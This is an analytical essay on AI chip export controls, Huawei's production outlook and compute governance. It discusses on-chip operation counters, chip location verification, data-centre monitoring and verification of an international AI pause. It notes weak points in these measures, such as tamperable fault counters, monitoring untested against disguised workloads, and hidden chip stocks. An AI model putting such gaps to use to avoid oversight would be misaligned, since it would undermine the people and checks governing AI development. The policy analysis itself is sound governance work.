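Huawei makes up for weak chips partly by wiring more of them together. Its new system links 8,192 chips, while Nvidia links 72 at full speed in one rack. Chips far apart in Huawei's system have to share connections that can become congested, so its real performance depends heavily on the software and workload. Phoenix's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), a transcript of a Huawei press session, mentions a cluster of 256,000 chips that Huawei is now deploying and testing. A few clusters of that size could train very large models for China's best laboratories, but China would have to produce many more chips to become an important supplier to anyone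 else.

Huawei's long-term bet is LogicFolding, a technique that stacks layers of computing circuits. Huawei is trying it on phone chips first and doesn't plan to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030. By 2031 it hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process, but Nvidia should be stacking finer circuits from 2028.

Stacking large chips is hard because larger dies are more likely to have defects, and one bad die ruins the stack. If 70% of Huawei's small phone chips work, the same defect rate would leave about 12% of the largest AI dies working, and only about 1% of stacks made from two untested dies. But the dies in the Ascend 950 are half that size, so about 35% of them would work, and Huawei could test each die before joining it to another. The United States can't easily stop Huawei from stacking chips, because export controls cover few of the machines that bond them together.

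### Reasons to expect more from China

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) predicted that the company could not make 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate is 50% higher than theirs, mainly because Huawei built a chip that uses ordinary memory, which Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for the leading models. Patel and colleagues also calculated that, if memory were not a constraint, China could make over 5 million of the older Ascend 910C in 2026, equivalent to about 4 million H100s, or a sixth of Nvidia's output. A breakthrough in memory could therefore increase Chinese production several-fold within a year or two.

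Huawei has moved up the release of the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by three quarters (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026), and analysts at Morgan Stanley think that better packaging, networking and software are narrowing the effective gap. But Yu Chengdong, who runs Huawei's phone business, has admitted that China's advanced factories cannot meet the demand for phone chips and AI chips at once, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Chinese engineers are still developing their own extreme ultraviolet machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Shenzhen team's prototype could produce the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. High-volume production would take years longer.

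In Epoch AI's most optimistic case for 2030, Chinese memory makers process 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028. But Huawei's production would be growing about fourfold a year, and two more years at that rate would take it past Nvidia's 2028 output.

Huawei could hardly keep up that rate with memory alone. Thirty percent of 2 million wafers is 600,000, and four times that is 2.4 million, more than all the memory China would be making, including memory for phones and PCs. After 2030, most of the growth would have to come from better chips. If Nvidia's output grew by half each year after 2028, Huawei's would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year for five years to match it in 2035, starting from the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range.

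A Chinese lead in 2030 looks very unlikely, with perhaps a 1% chance. Chinese lithography, stacked chips and a fall in American spending could change that by 2035. A reasonable guess for that year is a 75% chance that the American-led group still makes most of the world's AI compute, a 10% chance that China does, and a 15% chance that neither is clearly ahead.

### Allies with a veto

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands will probably not lead the industry on their own, because each controls only part of it, but each could withhold that part. Of the three, only Taiwan has openly tried to use finished chips against another country. It briefly threatened South Africa, a tiny customer, which showed how cautious it is. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, so it is unlikely to cut off a major buyer without American approval.

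The Dutch veto is becoming more important. Besi, a Dutch company, is the leading maker of the machines that bond finished dies together, which Huawei may need for LogicFolding. Chinese buyers accounted for about 27% of Besi's sales in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. The Netherlands has not restricted exports of these machines, and companies in the first country to do so will lose a good deal of business.

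American dependence on Taiwan may decline. TSMC has said it plans to put about 30% of its most advanced capacity in Arizona. Once those plants are running, a US president could use American law to direct part of TSMC's output to American buyers without Taiwan's approval.

A war over Taiwan would upset every forecast, because it would stop most advanced chip production, and any country that could still make chips would probably keep them. China would have some leverage because it makes many of the older chips that cars, medical devices and weapons need. The Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War* warns that China could threaten to embargo these chips to keep other countries from defending Taiwan.

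### How China treats foreign buyers

China already dominates some goods that AI needs and has begun to sell AI computing abroad, so there is evidence of how it would behave as a leading supplier. Its government favours sales it can later stop and tries to keep production know-how at home.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the design of "2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chips" among the technologies that would need an export licence. These chips place several dies side by side on a shared base or stack them, and nearly all leading AI chips now do one or both.

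The draft would not stop Huawei from selling chips, because products made with the listed technologies are outside the draft's scope, according to China's commerce ministry (2026). A Malaysian data centre could still buy Ascend chips, but a Malaysian company that wanted to license Huawei's designs and make similar chips itself would need Beijing's permission.

The ministry also exempted technology that is already public. It promised near-automatic licences for other cases, including open-source releases, Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, joint research with foreign partners, and Chinese chip designs that foreign factories manufacture. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025, would get extra help. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule also gave friendly countries easier access, though to chips rather than to the knowledge China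 would ration.

Foreigners could use restricted Chinese models over the internet without a licence, but a Chinese company would need one to install such a model on a foreign customer's computers. In a dispute, Beijing could order the company to close a customer's online account, but an installed model would keep working. Reuters reported in July that officials were discussing whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models altogether, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

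The ministries took comments until 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, their Announcement No. 48 (2026) requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies and state the recipient, country and intended use. An earlier revision of the catalogue, covering gallium extraction and battery materials, went from draft to law in about six months, so the final AI list could come in the spring of 2027. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes that earlier change.

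The solar part of the draft is probably the best guide to how China would use a lead in chips, because China already dominates solar panels. The draft would ban exports of the technology for making perovskite modules, a promising new kind of panel, but anyone could still buy the panels. China would keep its foreign customers while making it harder for them to become competitors. It has been stricter with rare earths, where it restricts the magnets as well as the know-how. It uses those restrictions mostly in disputes, and they can influence companies even when suspended. Chambers' *International Trade* advised companies to keep complying with the October 2025 controls during the suspension, because China had not abolished them.

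Huawei's sales favour customers at home. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in the autumn that Ascend production fell far short of domestic demand and that the company had no plans for a full expansion abroad. Huawei has also raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre, half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

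Huawei has nevertheless started to sell abroad. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reported that on 30 November Huawei offered foreign customers computing on its Ascend 950 chips through its cloud service, two months after offering it to Chinese customers. Huawei is also exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt and has considered running the chips in its Latin American cloud. Beijing supports these efforts because it wants other countries to adopt Chinese technology. But customers abroad are getting small quantities, so far mostly through a rental service that Huawei could end at any time.

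A company that is trying to win customers has reason to be generous, so this may make China look more generous than it would be in the 2030s. The United States also let its companies sell their best chips to China before 2022.

### When withholding pays

A producer's government should withhold chips from a buyer if

D + H > P + F

D is the value to the government of holding the buyer back. H is the value of using the chips at home, beyond what home buyers pay for them. P is the profit the country's chipmakers lose. F is the future leverage the government loses as the buyer finds or builds another source.

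Suppose a country buys $20 billion worth of chips a year, and the chipmakers earn a 60% margin. In a glut, nobody else wants the chips, so P is $12 billion. In a shortage, other customers might take 95% of them at the same price, which would reduce P to $0.6 billion. H is zero in a glut, because home buyers already have all the chips they are willing to pay for. It could be large in a shortage, because chipmakers let queues form and some buyers in them would pay much more than the list price.

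The rule therefore simplifies to withholding in a glut if D is greater than P + F, and in a shortage if D + H is greater than F.

The type of buyer mainly changes D. D is large for a rival, close to zero for a neutral state and negative for an ally, since a weaker ally makes the producer weaker too. In a glut, a government has no good reason to withhold chips from neutral states or allies. In a shortage, it has to weigh its own developers' gains against the damage to its relations and future sales.

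In a glut, whether the government would withhold chips from a rival depends on how much it cares about AI. The $12 billion a year it would give up is a little over 1% of US military spending. An official who expects AI to decide the next war would consider that a bargain, but one who sees AI as just another industry would want the money. A glut also makes D smaller, because a rival falls behind more slowly if other countries add chips more slowly, and it can more easily rent or smuggle cheap chips.

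F depends on whether the buyer can get chips from another supplier. At present a neutral state that lost its American chips could get very few from China, so the United States would lose little leverage in the short run. If Huawei could offer Brazil or Indonesia a hundred thousand good chips, a country cut off by the United States would become Huawei's customer for years. Competition between the two suppliers would then protect neutral buyers better than promises from either. F is already low for China as a buyer of American chips, because Beijing is turning H200s away and would probably keep building its own industry whatever the United States did.

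Governments do not add up these four quantities so neatly. American farmers got an embargo lifted even though it cost little, and Russia persisted with one that was ruinously expensive. The rule is therefore a better guide to the pressures on a government than to what it will do.

### A forecast

The published forecasts deal mostly with how many chips each side will make, not whether a leading producer would share them. The likelihoods below are therefore judgements based on the rule and the record of past suppliers. "Withholding" means that, for a whole year, government rules block at least half of the advanced chips the buyer would otherwise buy from that producer. Licence or reporting requirements do not count if the chips still arrive. The likelihoods assume no war over Taiwan.

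| Case | Rival | Neutral state | Ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led producers, shortage | 95% | 20% | 5% |
| US-led producers, glut | 75% | 5% | 1% |
| China leads, shortage | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| China leads, glut | 35% | 5% | 2% |

If a US-led group dominated AI chips during a shortage, nearly everything would favour withholding them from China. Chipmakers would lose almost nothing, American developers want the chips, and members of both US parties support the controls. Neutral states would mostly face conditions, such as the licences that the United States now requires for Malaysia and Thailand. The collapse of the AI Diffusion Rule suggests that caps on dozens of countries are hard to sustain, but the rule was never really tested, and an administration could impose a tighter version if American companies were desperate for chips. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could retaliate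 by withholding their own part of the supply chain. If an ally did lose its chips, it would probably be one like Britain or Canada, which have no such leverage. Germany and the United States both held back masks from close allies during the pandemic, which shows that allies can be cut off in a shortage.

A glut would test American policy towards China. Nvidia has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, so if American cloud companies stopped buying, Nvidia would lobby hard to sell to China. The government gave way on sales of the H20 and H200 when chips were much scarcer. The figure is still 75% because Congress may soon put a ban into law, and because the main controls have lasted through two administrations, including one willing to use them in bargaining. Neutral states and allies would have little to fear, since American companies would be competing to sell to them.

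If China led in AI chips and they were scarce, its government would probably supply its own developers first, as it does now. The United States would be served last, and China could use the American controls of the 2020s as an excuse. Neutral states would be somewhat worse off than under an American lead, because Chinese officials already decide which companies get scarce chips, and no Chinese court or farm lobby is likely to stop them. China's partners would do better, but they hold no veto over its supply chain and could not retaliate as the Dutch could against the United States.

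The most uncertain figure in the table is the 35% for a rival when China leads in a glut. China has kept selling solar panels, batteries and most other goods to countries it quarrels with, and it would gain from American dependence on its chips. It would probably use export licences as it did with magnets, causing a shortage for a few weeks and then bargaining. The chance of at least one such cut-off during five years of Chinese dominance is perhaps 80%, far higher than the chance of a lasting ban. Americans might not be buying many of the chips, because their government would probably restrict Chinese hardware in data centres, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment.

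Between 2030 and 2035, a US-led group should be dominant about 85% of the time and China about 5%, with neither dominant for the remaining 10%. Chip markets swing between shortage and glut, and half the time in each is as good a guess as any. These estimates imply a 75% chance that, in a typical year, a dominant producer is withholding chips from its main rival, a 12% chance that it is withholding them from a given neutral state, and a 3% chance for a given ally. Neutral states and allies face most of their risk during shortages, so anyone planning for that risk should watch the number of new chip factories at least as closely as diplomacy.

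Several things would change these numbers:

- **Chinese memory.** If CXMT reaches 100,000 HBM wafers a month well before the end of 2028, or sells HBM as fast as the Korean kind, a Chinese lead by 2035 becomes more likely than 10%.
- **Chinese lithography.** A working chip from a Chinese extreme ultraviolet machine would be important, and a factory making thousands of good wafers a month with one would be much more so.
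- **The final Chinese catalogue.** If Beijing adds finished chips to the list, or uses the chip-design licence to refuse a neutral country, China would look more like a producer that withholds.
- **Sales instead of rentals.** If Huawei sells tens of thousands of chips outright to foreign buyers while Chinese companies are still waiting for theirs, Beijing cares more about foreign customers than the table assumes.
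- **American law.** If Congress bans Blackwell sales to China, the 75% for a glut should rise to about 85% for as long as the ban lasts.
- **American treatment of neutral states.** A new cap on the number of chips a country like India or Brazil may import would be the clearest sign that the United States had moved from denying chips to its rival to rationing them for everyone.

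## What chip rationing does to compute governance

Safety researchers proposed governing AI through compute because chips can be detected, counted and withheld from particular users, and because a few firms make nearly all of them. Export controls depend on the same features. A government that restricts supply for its own reasons can build some of the systems that safety rules would need, but it also gives buyers reasons to leave the supply chain those rules depend on. The balance between these effects varies a good deal with the kind of rule.

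### What a supplier can ask for

A government that can block chip sales can set conditions for allowing them. A buyer should accept a condition if complying costs less than the loss from a cut-off multiplied by how much complying lowers the chance of one. For example, a Malaysian data-centre company that would lose $1 billion a year without American chips should accept $20 million of security audits and customer checks if they lower its risk of a cut-off by more than two percentage points. A condition that cost it $500 million would have to lower the risk by more than fifty points, and few buyers trust Washington that much after the reversals of 2025. An unreliable supplier can therefore still get buyers to accept modest safety conditions, but probably not severe ones.

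A supplier is also less likely to lose sales by imposing conditions during a shortage than during a glut, because if one buyer walks away, the next in the queue takes the chips.

Foreign companies are already giving the United States concessions that no safety regulator has managed to get. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to American auditors. It covers a little over 100,000 chips so far, compared with the 5.9 million that Nvidia will make this year.

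Rivalry with China has also produced much tighter supervision than safety concerns did. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety set reporting duties for cloud providers with very large clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) gives the cut-off as 10²⁰ operations a second plus a fast network. That is about 100,000 H100s. The remote-access rule of November 2026 applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of 760 H100s.

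This leverage is weakest over China, where it would matter most. The United States refuses to sell China its best chips whatever China does, so it can't offer them in exchange for Chinese safety measures. It did offer the H200 with conditions, but Beijing left most of the chips in Hong Kong.

### Rules triggered by training compute

Several laws apply only to AI models trained with more than a set number of operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then assess the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety at the largest AI developers, uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

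Export restrictions do little direct harm to these laws, which apply to developers regardless of who made their chips. Restrictions could even help enforce them. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Sales records would provide a rough check. A company that owns 5,000 H100s and runs them at 40% of their theoretical speed would need more than a year and a half to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a regulator could rule out a secret run of that size. The check fails if the company also has smuggled chips or chips from a supplier that doesn't share its records.

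The number of operations used to train a model is also becoming a worse guide to what it can do. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement has come from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10²⁶ misses some capable models. He added that relying on this threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic supported SB 53's threshold as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵.

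McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible than most corporate advice on regulation, though Anthropic also benefits from being known as efficient.

Moving the threshold will help only for a while. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At 3-fold, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. At 60-fold, the same drop would take about seven months, whereas the United States needed eighteen months to replace the AI Diffusion Rule.

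Chip restrictions may speed up gains in compute efficiency, since a developer with too few chips has more reason to economise. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) notes that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, on chips that complied with American limits. Chinese developers also publish many of their models, which spreads their efficiency gains. But Anthropic has also become very efficient without being under an export ban, which suggests that most of the gains would have happened without restrictions.

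### Is compute the right thing to control?

Gupta and Reddie go much further than Anthropic. They call the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it a mirage. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. A Chinese-made dataset called *Zhousidun* exists to train software that picks out radar and missile parts on American and allied warships. No plausible limit on training compute would restrict either the models or the dataset. Gupta and Reddie propose that governments define weaponization by what a system can do and what people intend to do with it, and measure it with regularly updated tests.

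This is a strong objection to using chip controls to keep AI out of weapons, but a weaker one to compute governance aimed at the most capable general models, which is what Barnett has in mind. Barnett fears systems that could design their successors, which a program that recognises destroyers cannot do, or that could cause a catastrophe on their own. The most capable general models have so far needed a great deal of compute.

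Exactly how much is disputed. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" of the 2026 models need not include the strongest. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, then Anthropic's best public model, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, though Anthropic has not published the figure. If he is right and newer methods cut the requirement to a third, an equally good model would still take 10²⁶.

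Even 10²⁶ operations is no longer much compute for a country. About 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed could perform them in a month, and China had an estimated 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Chip denial can't stop Chinese developers from training a model of that size, but it can still limit how many they train, how many experiments they run first and how many people can use the results. A safety rule has to prevent even one such run, so it needs much better coverage than an export control meant to keep a rival behind.

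### Data centres and their customers

A company that rents out chips records how many each customer uses, for how long, how they are connected and how much power they draw, because it needs this information for billing. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as possible now. In cooperative data centres, software that analyses power use, network traffic and chip activity has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has properly tested this software against customers who disguise their work.

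Rented compute is therefore the easiest kind to oversee, and the remote-access rule will make data centres worldwide check more closely who is renting. This helps because most proposals for supervising AI through cloud companies start with such identity checks, and customers can now hide less easily behind a subsidiary.

But the rule makes the data centre check where the customer is headquartered, not what the customer is training, except to apply the exemption for recommender systems. A Norwegian company could train a dangerous model on 50,000 chips without anyone having to file a form, while a provider would need a licence to let a Chinese company forecast the weather on 1,000.

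The rule may also lead companies to split up the compute it covers. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest, since linked data centres count together towards the limit. Regulators looking for large training runs would rather have these customers in one place.

Some of the Chinese customers will leave altogether and use Huawei's chips, or smuggled ones, at home. This serves the goal of denial, because they will have less compute, but it makes it harder to see what the world's leading developers are training. A foreign government might one day get access to records of ByteDance's work in a Malaysian data centre, but only Beijing can get records of its work in Inner Mongolia.

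### Controls inside the chip

An on-chip mechanism is a function built into a chip that can report or limit where and how someone uses it. The mechanism would stay in place even if the chip were smuggled, so it could fix many of the weaknesses of rules that exist only on paper. Ansari examined 20 mechanisms for governing hardware, some on the chip and some around it, and rated how close each is to working. The ones an international treaty would need most are the least developed.

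A mechanism that counts the operations a chip performs is one of them. Ansari describes three ways to build it:

- Spread thousands of small circuits across the chip, each of which allows it to work only while a licence has some allowance left. With 10,000 circuits of up to 40,000 transistors each, this would take up at most half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The circuits would have no single protective shell around them.
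- Put one supervising processor in a sealed case with the AI chip and make all data pass through it. A single case is easier to protect, but a single breach defeats it, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip.
- Adapt the counters that the H100 already has for finding faults. This is cheapest and weakest, because a skilled owner could tamper with them.

By one estimate that Ansari cites, chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such a system and four more years to get it into enough chips. If they started in early 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. The American-led group will probably still dominate production then, but by 2035 a Chinese lead will no longer be a remote possibility.

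The four-year deployment time depends on how fast the world adds chips. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip has the mechanism, 97% of the world's compute would have it after four years. At 30% growth a year, the share would be 65%. A slump in the chip market would therefore delay on-chip oversight and weaken chip denial.

Checking a chip's location is much easier. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that nobody can copy out of it, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip with a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look farther away. The method does not reveal what the chip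 is computing. It is mainly useful against smuggling, and *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses it as a tool for enforcing export controls.

### The quarrel over the H20

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks". According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. In the translation published in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American AI experts' disclosure that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It gave no technical evidence that the H20 had either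 function.

The lawmakers' proposal was apparently the Chip Security Act, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). The regulator did not name the experts, but several American researchers had been arguing for such mechanisms, partly for AI safety. Beijing could treat their papers as evidence of a threat without distorting them much.

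Nvidia wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post it published in English and Chinese, that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The post also urged American policymakers to drop the idea of building tracking or shutdown features into hardware, and called such features a gift to hackers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

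It is hard to know how worried Beijing was, because keeping the H20 out helped Huawei, which gave Chinese officials a reason to do it even if they trusted the chip. But the worry had some basis. If a chip needs a new licence from its maker every few months, its owner is as exposed to a cut-off as someone who rents computing power. The better an on-chip mechanism works, the more power it gives to whoever controls it, and a buyer cannot be sure that this power will be used only for safety.

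Meanwhile the American location bills became more likely to pass. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalled Nvidia's staff telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. By then the Senate was considering the bill as one of three chip-security measures for its annual defence bill, and whether it passes that way depends on the final text.

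In sixteen months, Nvidia went from calling tracking a gift to hackers to requiring neoclouds abroad to use Fleet Intelligence. It can say that Fleet Intelligence is different because the customer runs the software, but that would probably not reassure a Chinese official. In its announcement, Nvidia presented the requirement as a way to fight smuggling and protect American national security, and did not mention AI safety.

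Location checks for safety would need Chinese buyers to accept them too, and that has become much harder because the technology is now associated with a bill meant to keep chips away from China. Ten years ago, a neutral body might have been able to propose them as a kind of seal or meter.

### Verifying an international agreement

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *The Closing Window* asks what would have to stay true for governments to be able to halt AI development later, if they decided they must. The plan it assumes has these parts:

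- Governments ban training runs above a set number of operations.
- They gather all but small clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
- They track chip production, so that new chips go only to those data centres.
- They restrict research that would get around the limit, such as work on training a model across many small sites.
- Each country lets others check that it is complying.

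Barnett thinks tracking chips as they leave a few factories is considerably easier than finding ones already sold. He therefore wants the supply chain to stay as concentrated as it is, and he thinks a shift to a more diffuse one would be difficult to reverse.

Some writers fear that denying buyers chips will push them to build their own supply chains, as Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024. They think a supplier that denies chips for long enough loses both the market and the ability to oversee it.

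The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because controls on chipmaking machines keep the supply chain concentrated, while bans on finished chips give buyers a reason to build a second supply chain. Someone who cared only about verification would probably withhold the machines, sell the chips, and keep a record of each chip.

China might have left the American supply chain even if it could have bought chips freely, since it was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before 2022. If China was going to build a second supply chain anyway, the controls on chipmaking machines affect only its size and timing.

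The Chinese chip supply chain is still small. Huawei's largest data centre, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But the number of chips outside the system matters to an inspector, however small their share. The 120,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei will make this year with Chinese memory could perform 10²⁶ operations in under a month. The world should have about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, so a registry that accounted for 99% of them would still miss 400,000.

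A second supply chain also consists of only a handful of factories, mainly those of SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, and inspectors could monitor them as easily as TSMC's if they were allowed in. American officials can demand records from TSMC because its plants use American tools, but once SMIC uses Chinese tools, only Beijing can demand its records. No agency sees both sets of records. Under a treaty, China would have to agree to open the factories that the United States has spent years trying to hold back, even though inspectors' notes on their output and yields would be very useful for writing the next export control.

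Denying China chips has also led directly to smuggling, which makes China's stock harder to account for. Barnett notes that smuggled chips leave no formal records for investigators to follow, and such chips made up about a third of that stock, by estimate, at the end of 2025. To join an agreement honestly, China would have to declare chips that its companies obtained in violation of American law. The United States could promise not to punish them, but some owners would surely prefer to stay silent.

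Each side would need to trust the monitoring equipment. Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces, as with the seals that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors use on nuclear material. This standard is sensible and much easier to meet. After the H20 dispute, though, China is unlikely to accept equipment designed by an American company, and the United States is just as unlikely to accept equipment designed by a Chinese one. Barnett's last resort doesn't require that trust. Governments could switch the chips off or unplug them and let a rival's inspectors look, but they would lose everything useful the chips were doing.

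### A coordinated slowdown

Slowing AI down became a practical subject in 2026, when the heads of several leading companies backed the idea. Most current proposals would make companies measure and limit their own work, and depend far more on the companies' internal records than on who sells chips to whom.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, with the chip-hours used, and publish how much goes to making models more capable. In their example, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its compute for this, while one that is slowing down uses 20%, and 51% to serve customers. They concede that a determined company could cheat the basic version, but argue that stronger audits would keep the error to about 6%. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also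 lists compute allocation as one of three things it wants to report publicly, and plans to let outside evaluators into the company.

A second approach is to measure the models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's results. He likes the measure as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, partly because it doesn't cover the later training stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code.

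Denying chips to China makes a slowdown in AI development easier for American companies to accept. Chinese models trail American ones by some months, partly because Chinese developers have less compute, so American companies could slow down by about that much without losing their lead. Without the chip controls, the gap would probably be smaller.

A freeze on compute today would leave China with less than a tenth of the world's supply. After four years of export controls, Chinese officials could easily see the freeze as another one. They might want chips, or the right to catch up first, as a condition of joining.

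The slowdown would also last only until hidden computers caught up. The table shows roughly how long that would take. It assumes that 800 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed perform 10²⁵ operations in a year, that the hidden project has one year for its training run, and that the compute needed for a dangerous model falls steadily.

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Compute a dangerous model needs at the start | Falls 3-fold a year | Falls 10-fold a year | Falls 60-fold a year |
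|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 10²⁶ | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 800 | 10²⁷ | 4.2 years | 2 years | 13 months |
| 8,000 | 10²⁶ | At once | At once | At once |
| 8,000 | 10²⁷ | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |

Each tenfold increase in hidden chips shortens the safe period by about two years if methods improve slowly and about seven months if they improve fast. A stock of 8,000 H100s is less than half a percent of what China already had at the end of 2025. A commenter on LessWrong also concluded from Anthropic's disclosure that secret projects are easier than planners had supposed and that a pause could not last as long.

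The figures are probably too pessimistic for a serious agreement, which would also restrict research and so slow improvements in methods. Barnett thinks so few people can advance the frontier that governments would notice if many of them vanished into a secret programme. Governments would lose that advantage if AI systems did the research themselves. McCandlish already expects AI's growing share of algorithmic research to speed up progress even if training runs do not get much bigger.

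### Rules that follow the producer

Gupta and Reddie also argue that because the United States never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, it had no fixed standard for judging changes to the rules, and security became a label for whatever threshold was convenient. The record of the past two years supports this well. When the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy but did not discuss the misuse the rule was supposed to prevent. It then let Nvidia sell H200s to China for a share of the proceeds.

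The November 2026 rule continues the pattern. It added controls on remote access but formally abolished most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export control on the weights of advanced models, which was one of the few parts of the American system aimed at AI models themselves. The exemption for companies headquartered in the United States also fits the pattern. The limit of 12 million TPP may change again, because the government is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and Morrison Foerster recommends that industry focus on that number.

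A clearer definition would help less than Gupta and Reddie suggest. President Trump could have revoked a well-defined rule as easily as a vague one, and H20 sales resumed as part of a trade deal that involved magnets. The safety conditions lacked a strong interest group that would suffer if they were removed.

Rivalry with China supplies such an interest. Biden's reporting rule for large models lasted fifteen months, while the core chip controls on China are more than four years old. Safety researchers could reasonably accept the export-control system as it is and try to add their conditions to it. They would get experienced officials and real penalties, but Washington may give up a safety condition in a trade deal over soybeans or magnets, and foreign governments will judge every condition by what it does for American companies.

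An Indian or Brazilian official has good reason to doubt that a supplier's conditions are safety rules. Gupta and Reddie argue that compute limits push poorer countries into renting AI from American companies, while the surveillance systems that already threaten people there fall outside the limits because they need little compute. A supplier country that wanted its conditions to look like safety rules could start by applying them to its own companies at home. The United States does not require an American cloud company in Texas to check what its large customers are training.

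### If China led

American power over compute depends on foreign chip factories using American technology. China is unlikely to make most of the world's AI chips before 2035, and to do so it would have to build factories that no longer need that technology. Much of the current system of compute governance would then have no legal basis, or nothing to apply to.

| Rule | What it depends on | What would happen |
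|---|---|---|
| Foreign direct product rule | American tools or software in the foreign factory | No hold on plants that use Chinese ones |
| Remote-access rule | Data centres with chips that American law covers | Would apply to older chips only |
| Location checks by law or by Nvidia | American chip designers | Would apply to older chips only |
| Dutch and Japanese controls on machines | Chinese need for foreign machines and parts | Little effect, except on any part still imported |
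| EU duties above 10²⁵ operations | Access to the European market | Would still apply, whoever made the chips |
| SB 53 | Developers' business in California | Would still apply |
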